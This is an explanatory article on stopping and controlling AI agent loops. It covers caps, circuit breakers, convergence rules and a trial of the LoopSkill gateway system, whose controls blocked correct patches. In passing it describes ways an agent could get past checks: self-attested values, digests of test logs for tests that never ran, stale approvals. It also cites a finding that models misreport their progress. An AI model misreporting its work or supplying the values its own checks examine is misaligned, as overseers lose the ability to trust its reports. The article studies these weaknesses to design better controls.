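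These extra calls arrive when the service is least able to handle them. The IEEE Computer Society article *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* calls this a retry storm and warns that it can take down an entire system. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes how an agent can also do this to itself by making dozens of tool calls at once, exceeding its own usage limit, and using up the rest of its allowance on retries. The blog recommends retrying an operation at most two or three times in total across all layers.

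Agents that start other agents create a similar problem. If each of the shop's five attempts starts a helper with its own five attempts, the total is 30. If those helpers can start helpers too, it is 155, and without a limit on depth there is no maximum. Having every helper draw on the same counter as its parent solves this. The breaker must check and reduce that counter in a single step, or two helpers could both read the counter as having one attempt left and both take it.

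Restarting a loop can reset the count used to enforce its limit, as happens with Claude Code's spending cap. A freeCodeCamp tutorial builds an agent loop limited to five turns and 15,000 tokens, and the program checks both limits before each model call. If either is exceeded, the program raises an exception, because a caller could too easily ignore a return value. However, the loop resets both counts to zero whenever it starts. The breaker could instead have read them from the program's permanent record of every turn.

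### Caps, repetition and circuit breakers

Designers can choose from several kinds of stop, and only some of them guarantee an end.

| Stop | Trips when | Guarantees an end? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The loop has used its attempts | Yes, with a time limit on each attempt | One attempt may cost far more than another |
| Spending cap | The recorded cost reaches a limit | Only if every repetition costs something and the program counts it | A step that hangs without spending anything |
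| Repetition detection | The same call keeps returning the same result | No | An agent that keeps trying new but useless things |
| Circuit breaker | Calls to a service keep failing | No, because it tries again after a wait | Calls that succeed but achieve nothing |

Each attempt in a run usually uses more tokens than the last because the model rereads the whole conversation each time. In freeCodeCamp's illustration, the first attempt uses 100 tokens and the second 200. If that pattern continued, five attempts would use 1,500 tokens and fifty would use 127,500, so raising the cap tenfold would raise token use 85-fold. Many services charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it.

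A spending cap limits cost directly, but a loop can still exceed it. The freeCodeCamp program compares the tokens already used with the limit, so at 14,900 tokens, still under the limit, it allows another call of any size. A stricter program would reserve the most tokens the next call could use before making it.

In *Agent Circuit Breakers*, Tian Pan objects that a step cap stops an agent only after it has wasted all its steps. He expects the team to raise the cap when a hard task hits it, which makes the next runaway loop more expensive. He recommends adding a limit on spending per minute. An agent that normally spends ten cents on a request would trip this limit soon after it began spending five dollars a minute.

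Pan's main addition is repetition detection. The program keeps a list of recent tool calls and their arguments, and puts them in a standard form so that an extra space doesn't make a repeated call look new. It looks for repeated calls that return the same result each time, since a changing result may be useful information. It also checks whether the agent is alternating between two actions that undo each other. Pan would first warn the agent and give it one more step, and end the run only if the repetition continued.

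He gives no measurements, but the advice is sensible, and he keeps a step cap as the final safeguard. He also suggests that the agent regularly report its progress, including how many steps remain, and that a separate process check that the number is falling. This suggestion is weaker because Wang and colleagues found that models often misreport or omit their progress partway through a task, so the check could stop a good run or prolong a bad one.

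A circuit breaker has three states. In Fowler's version, it starts closed, as an electrical circuit is when current can flow, and lets calls through to the service. After five failures, it opens and immediately returns an error without contacting the service. After a set interval, it becomes half-open and allows one trial call. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes and resets its failure count, but if it fails, the breaker opens again and the wait restarts.

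The wait before a trial call gives the service time to recover, as Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains. That makes sense for an overloaded server, but a bug that the model cannot fix will be no easier to fix ten minutes later. A breaker that allowed a trial every ten minutes would permit 144 calls a day indefinitely.

A circuit breaker may never open on a failing agent loop, because in Fowler's simple version every successful call resets the failure count. A model that writes one bad patch after another is still answering every request successfully. Circuit breakers are useful for protecting the services that a loop calls, but the breaker for the loop itself should have no half-open state. Once it trips, it should stay open until a person resets it. freeCodeCamp calls its limits a circuit breaker, but they are a fixed cap, which suits an agent loop better.

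### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

A fixed cap treats an improving loop the same as a stalled one. Shrivastava tested whether a program could tell them apart by comparing successive drafts. One model answered a question from supplied passages, a second criticised the answer, and the first revised it, for up to six rounds.

After each round, a program converted the draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

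distance = 1 − cosine similarity between this draft and the last

The loop stopped if the distance stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. A fuller version also stopped if the critic approved the answer or a model judge found no improvement. Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each of 60 questions and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences in the drafts could not favour one rule.

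| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Drafts stop changing | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full version with critic and judge | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Best round, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The distance rule saved 38 per cent of the tokens without a detectable loss of quality. Adding the critic and judge made the loop stop sooner, but judging every round used more tokens than the skipped rounds saved. The critic alone saved no tokens because it never ended a run early.

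However, these savings are relative to a cap of six, which was too high for the task. A cap of three saved more tokens than the distance rule and scored about the same. Stopping at the first draft gave the highest average score of any practical rule, though its lead was small enough to be chance. Most of the questions need only a short answer, so revision had little to add. In one example from Shrivastava, the answer to a yes-or-no question about plant names grew from 16 words to 162 by the fourth round.

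The last row of the table suggests that the rules often returned the wrong draft, because choosing the best round would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785. Some of that gain is probably noise. The scores came from a small model and varied enough that the highest of six would beat the average even if all six drafts were equally good. Shrivastava's other results support the narrower conclusion that a small distance shows the text has settled, but not that the answer is right. A maker that submits the same wrong patch twice would also satisfy the rule.

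### Stopping when nothing is missing

Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoop*, check for missing information as well as change. Their program treats a request as a set of slots, the pieces of information that the answer must contain. After each round, a model compares the draft with a short summary of the evidence and decides whether anything is missing. The controller then does one of three things:

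- If evidence is missing, it lets the agent call more tools.
- If the evidence is there but the answer doesn't use it, it has the model write the answer and stops.
- If the answer is complete, it stops.

A second test compares each round's tool calls and results with those of the previous round. If both are nearly the same and the answer is complete, the controller stops further planning. A hard limit on rounds applies throughout.

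Zheng and colleagues tried this on 1,855 requests and compared it with three existing ways of running agents. The largest reduction in token costs in any comparison was 88.44 per cent. Their other headline figure, 76.85 per cent, is the reduction in calls to outside services according to the abstract, but the reduction in the number of rounds according to the conclusion.

The test without slot control is more informative. On ToolBench, a set of requests that need several tools, the average run grew from 3.4 to 7.43 rounds and accuracy fell from 94 to 61 per cent. This test also removed the step that writes the final answer from the evidence, which may account for much of the lost accuracy.

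Zheng and colleagues don't report how often the program stopped wrongly. The nearest figure comes from 96 requests they labelled by hand, where the verifier's precision was 0.84. If a positive decision means the answer was complete, about one in six of those decisions was wrong. The sample contained more difficult requests than usual, so the usual error rate is probably lower.

On ToolBench, their verifier ended 98.6 per cent of requests by marking the answer complete, but only about 94 per cent of answers were correct. If both figures come from the same runs, the program stopped with a wrong answer on at least about one request in 20.

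Comparing rounds can also fail to detect a stalled loop. The comparison measures overlap in wording, so a paraphrase of the same result counts as a change and can allow another round. Comparing embeddings would catch more paraphrases, but the maker's wording would still affect whether the loop appears to be making progress.

For code, the checker's output is a better signal. The shop's breaker could stop the loop when two successive patches fail exactly the same tests, even if the patches look different. It would sometimes stop too early, for example if the first patch prepared the code for a repair that needed two more steps.

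A rule like this should be able to end the loop early but never extend it. If the breaker stops the loop when the counter reaches zero or the same tests fail twice, the N × T guarantee holds even if the second rule is badly wrong.

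## When the controls block good work: the LoopSkill trial

Every control described so far can block good work as well as bad, and when a loop combines several controls, any one of them can block the work. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separates the roles more strictly than any of the loops above, and compares it with an ordinary coding agent. The system did not complete its own procedure in any of the 19 scored runs, although seven of those runs had produced a correct patch.

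### One code change through LoopSkill

LoopSkill divides a job among three agents and a program. A controller assigns work, a worker (the maker) edits the code, and a reviewer (the checker) judges the result but cannot edit it. The program, called the gateway, is the only component that can record progress. The controller and the gateway share the breaker's power, because the controller can propose another piece of work but the gateway must record it first.

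On the shop's discount bug, a successful run would go as follows:

1. The controller asks the gateway to prepare an assignment. The gateway records who should receive it, what it contains and how many times the controller may send it.
2. The controller sends the assignment and tells the gateway which worker received it.
3. The worker edits the files that the assignment covers. A helper program captures the whole patch and stores it with the worker's report, which nobody can then change.
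4. The controller asks the gateway to accept the result. The gateway checks that the report, patch, worker and assignment belong together.
5. The gateway prepares a second assignment, for the reviewer, who inspects that exact patch. The reviewer's decision comes back through the same steps.
6. A component outside the loop pauses the heartbeat, the timer that keeps waking the loop, and confirms that it has stopped. The gateway then records the job as finished.

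An agent can't skip a step by announcing that it is done. Even the "finished" status only closes LoopSkill's own record and doesn't authorize anyone to merge or publish the patch.

### Tying a verdict to exact files

A late edit can make an approval stale, just as it can make test results stale under Claude Code's goal command. If the worker tidies one more line after the reviewer approves the discount patch, the shop is about to use code that the reviewer never saw.

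LoopSkill guards against this with digests. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different string. The gateway stores the digest of the patch the worker submitted, and the reviewer's report has to refer to the same digest. The tidied patch has a different digest, so the old approval no longer applies.

The gateway also numbers each version of its record, and a request must give the current number. The gateway is designed to refuse requests based on an older state of the job, reports that belong to another assignment, and reports from agents it hasn't registered for that role, all without changing its record. The controller may try to repair a refused request, within limits, but it may not have the worker do the job again just because a reply went missing.

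Programmers already use a simpler version of this rule. On GitHub, a pull request is a proposed change awaiting review, and a project can require a new approval whenever the code changes. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends this setting because a developer could otherwise get one version approved and push another. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) extended the rule to changes in the code the pull request builds on. It also stopped approvals from separate pull requests from being combined.

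The stricter rule can remove approvals from pull requests whose contents nobody has changed. In *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline*, Bazarova explains to customers of the software company Gearset why a team can approve several pull requests, merge the first, and find the approvals on the others gone.

Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a production case in which the rule stopped a release at MewDesign, the company where they work. Their paper shares the title *Loop Engineering* with Osmani's essay. A new commit (a saved version of the code) voided the approval and test evidence for the previous one. An hour later, the reviewing agent found passing test results that still referred to an earlier state of the code, and it stopped instead of using them. This single episode shows that the rule can work but not how often it does.

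### What matching identifiers cannot prove

The gateway checks authority and identity but not whether the patch is correct. If the worker refunds the full price of a discounted item and the reviewer makes the same mistake, every identifier still matches and the gateway records the job as finished.

Test evidence has a similar weakness. The worker can supply evidence files from its own working folder, and their digests show only that the files haven't changed since the digests were computed. A log of tests that never ran would still have a valid digest. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise notes that a digital signature identifies who produced a record but does not make its claims true. Evidence-carrying termination at least recalculates the answer from recorded tool calls, whereas LoopSkill leaves that judgment to the reviewer.

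### Twenty repairs in thirty minutes each

Zhao and colleagues took 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software bugs, and ran each with three setups of OpenAI's Codex. The first was an ordinary agent. The second added a reviewer that could send the patch back once. The third was the full LoopSkill system. Each run had 30 minutes, including any time spent on procedure.

When a run's time was up, a separate program froze its patch and ran hidden tests on it once. The score depended only on the patch, so a LoopSkill run could earn full marks without finishing its procedure. Zhao and colleagues left two runs unscored because the agents had been exposed to an earlier solution or to private material.

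| Arrangement | Runs scored | Correct patches | Share correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 20 | 14 | 70 |
| Agent with a reviewer | 19 | 11 | 58 |
| LoopSkill | 19 | 7 | 37 |

The reviewer arrangement and LoopSkill both had a valid score on 18 tasks. Both succeeded or both failed on 14 of them, and only the reviewer arrangement solved the other four. If each of those four tasks had been equally likely to favor either side, there would have been a one-in-eight chance of all four favoring the same side. The ordinary agent solved six tasks that LoopSkill did not, and there were no tasks that only LoopSkill solved. On the same assumption, the chance of all six favoring the same side would be one in 32.

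LoopSkill's strict procedure used up part of the 30 minutes, and some runs probably stopped before a worker had started. This could explain the lower score, since the procedure doesn't make the worker a worse programmer. Six of the 19 runs are labelled as failing before or during setup, or before the controller had assigned any work. If none of those six produced a patch, LoopSkill solved seven of the remaining 13, or 54 per cent, close to the reviewer arrangement's 58 per cent. That is a guess, because the published results don't show which of the failed runs produced patches. The six runs belong in LoopSkill's total either way, because anyone using the product would have to get through its setup too.

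### Where the 19 runs stopped

LoopSkill labelled each run with the reason it stopped, and Zhao and colleagues sorted the labels into four groups.

| Cause | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and setup | 6 | The identifier of the agent's conversation did not arrive before a timeout |
| Report format | 8 | The report referred to the patch by a digest calculated with the wrong method |
| Message recovery | 3 | The system could not confirm the result of an assignment it had already sent |
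| Policy | 2 | An agent tried to open a private folder before setup |

In the identity and setup group, two runs timed out as the table describes. In two others, the gateway rejected the setup request because it did not fit the required format; one of these runs had already retried. Models often make this kind of mistake. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports about agents, includes 11 cases in which a model used a tool or argument that did not exist or got its name wrong.

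Report format errors stopped more runs than any other problem, including several that already had a patch. LoopSkill uses separate digests for each evidence file, the patch and the report, and the model had to put each one in the right field. It sometimes confused them, and some runs then used all their allowed repairs on the report without getting it accepted.

The three message-recovery failures came from a sensible rule. When an assignment may already have arrived, LoopSkill looks for the original instead of sending it again, because resending could put two workers on the same job. In these runs, time ran out before LoopSkill could determine what had happened.

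One of the two policy failures was a justified stop, because an agent that reads private material could spoil the experiment. In the other, the worker broke the protocol while starting up.

Zhao and colleagues devised the groups after seeing the labels, and a label doesn't necessarily name the root cause. One run in the report-format group also ended with an unconfirmed assignment, so it could have been placed in the message-recovery group. But none of the 19 labels records a reviewer finding a fault in the code. The labels suggest that the runs failed for procedural reasons. LoopSkill blocked the seven correct patches along with the 12 that failed the hidden tests.

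### Letting software fill in the forms

Zhao and colleagues want to keep the identity checks but move the clerical work from the model to ordinary software, which would calculate the digests and fill in the version number, assignment, role and file paths. The model would still interpret the bug, write the patch and respond to the review. In the shop's loop, the worker would call a single "submit this patch" command instead of assembling a form.

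They have not tested this version. If it worked perfectly, it could prevent most of the 14 failures in the first two groups, though a run that got past its report might still fail at a later step.

The software must also record the patch's digest when it hands the patch to the reviewer, and attach that digest to the verdict. If it instead used the digest of the latest patch when the reviewer submitted a verdict, an approval of the old code would receive the new code's identifier, and the check would always pass.

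The general fault is what Bhardwaj and colleagues call a self-attested check, in which the party being judged supplies the value that the check examines. An audit of their own release found three such checks. One recorded which checker had run by copying the checker's own answer. They recommend using a value that the party being judged cannot control.

*PCM* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents, applies this to tests. The agent names a saved version of the code. A trusted program copies that version into a fresh folder that the agent can't write to, runs the tests there and records the version's identifier. A digest of the agent's own folder would not be enough, because a settings file that version control ignores can change the test results without changing the digest.

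Message recovery needs a different repair, and Xu (2026) tested one in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*. Xu interrupted an agent's actions on a simulated ticket system at chosen moments, so the agent sometimes did not know whether an action had taken effect. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, simple designs repeated the action 117 times. A full design, which kept a permanent log and checked the ticket system for the outcome, never repeated it. When Xu removed only that check, the design still repeated nothing, but it could not determine the outcome of any of 100 crashes. LoopSkill's three runs similarly avoided duplicates but could not continue.

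The full design handled about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest one. It also refused to finish an action without a record, so when Xu made the record fail, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved. Another control, which rejected actions without valid authority, blocked all 100 unauthorised attempts, with no measured loss of speed in the simplest design that had it. These results come from one program on a small simulated target, but they suggest that designers should assess the drawbacks of each control separately.

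### How small refusal rates multiply

After setup, the discount patch has to pass through ten operations in LoopSkill. The worker's assignment takes four (prepare, send, store the report, accept the result), the reviewer's takes the same four, and closing the job takes two. Suppose each operation passes valid work 90 per cent of the time. If the refusals are independent, the share of valid work that gets through all ten is

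0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Each operation looks reliable, but 65 per cent of good patches don't make it through the whole sequence. For 90 per cent to make it through, each operation would have to pass valid work about 99 per cent of the time.

A second try at each operation would achieve this if it had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, since only one valid request in a hundred would then fail twice. But a model that has not identified which digest the form requires may well supply the wrong one again, and several LoopSkill runs did use up their repair attempts.

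LoopSkill did worse than the illustration. If each run had ten independent operations, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, about six or seven of the 19 runs should have finished, and the chance of none finishing would be roughly 0.03 per cent.

Adding operations of this kind doesn't make the accepted patches more likely to be correct, because only the reviewer considers whether the code works. The other operations catch stale approvals, duplicate assignments and reports from the wrong agent, so their value depends on how often those problems occur. They are probably rare in a half-hour repair by one worker, so LoopSkill carried out the extra operations with little chance of benefiting from them.

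Companies have had similar trouble with human approval. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, based on research from 2019, reports that requiring a senior manager or an outside board to approve software changes made delivery worse. It also found no evidence that formal outside approval led to fewer failed changes. Slow approval encouraged teams to release larger batches less often, which made each release riskier. DORA still recommends that someone other than the author approve each change, but suggests that a colleague do this during normal work, backed by automated tests.

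### The benefit that the trial did not measure

The comparison of correct patches is weaker evidence than the count of unfinished runs. Zhao and colleagues planned 140 runs on 60 tasks but cut the trial to 60 runs after seeing interim results, citing time, resources and doubts about whether the tasks suited the question. They had earlier chosen the 20 tasks they kept, without looking at outcomes. But because they stopped after seeing results, the comparison isn't a proper test, and they describe it as exploratory.

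Fourteen completed runs fell outside the final 20 tasks. LoopSkill solved three of its eight, and the reviewer arrangement solved two of its six. Including these runs would narrow the reviewer arrangement's lead from 21 percentage points to 15.

The agents also kept their memory between runs, so an arrangement that went second might have benefited from the first one's work. There is no sign that this helped LoopSkill. It finished three tasks behind the reviewer arrangement on the nine where it went second and one behind on the nine where it went first, though that difference means little with so few tasks.

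LoopSkill is designed for long jobs with interruptions, changing goals and several handovers. A 30-minute repair requires the full setup but rarely tests LoopSkill's ability to recover. Longer jobs might suit it better, or might give it more chances to get stuck. Results from Pang and colleagues' system are somewhat encouraging, because three of the five changes that it locked to an exact version for testing went on to a verified test release. The other two stopped before they were merged.

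In the most detailed case, a change took almost nine hours from plan to verified test release, including time spent waiting for people. About two of those hours passed because the system accepted only an exact approval phrase and the person approving had added extra words.

The trial also did not measure how often LoopSkill would accept wrong work, because no run finished. Measuring this would require deliberately submitting stale, mismatched and duplicate evidence alongside valid evidence, then counting how often LoopSkill accepted the invalid evidence or rejected the valid evidence. Zhao and colleagues propose a study of this kind.

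*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) did measure a benefit, for a system that also requires current evidence before a job can advance. In 1,800 runs with planted faults, a plain loop ended 31 times with work that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Adding a reviewer whose findings were only advisory reduced this to 14, and enforcing the review as a gate reduced it to two. According to the project page, the gate used almost the same number of tokens as the advisory review, so making a review binding need not add much token use. The experiment used one family of models and 24 tasks.

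That is a gain of 1.6 percentage points over the plain loop, while LoopSkill's solve rate was 22 points lower than the reviewer arrangement's. The two studies used different systems and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough guide. But if one system had both effects, the controls would be worth having only if a wrong patch did at least about 14 times as much harm as a correct patch does good. That might be true of a payment system, but probably not of a discount code on a small shop's website.
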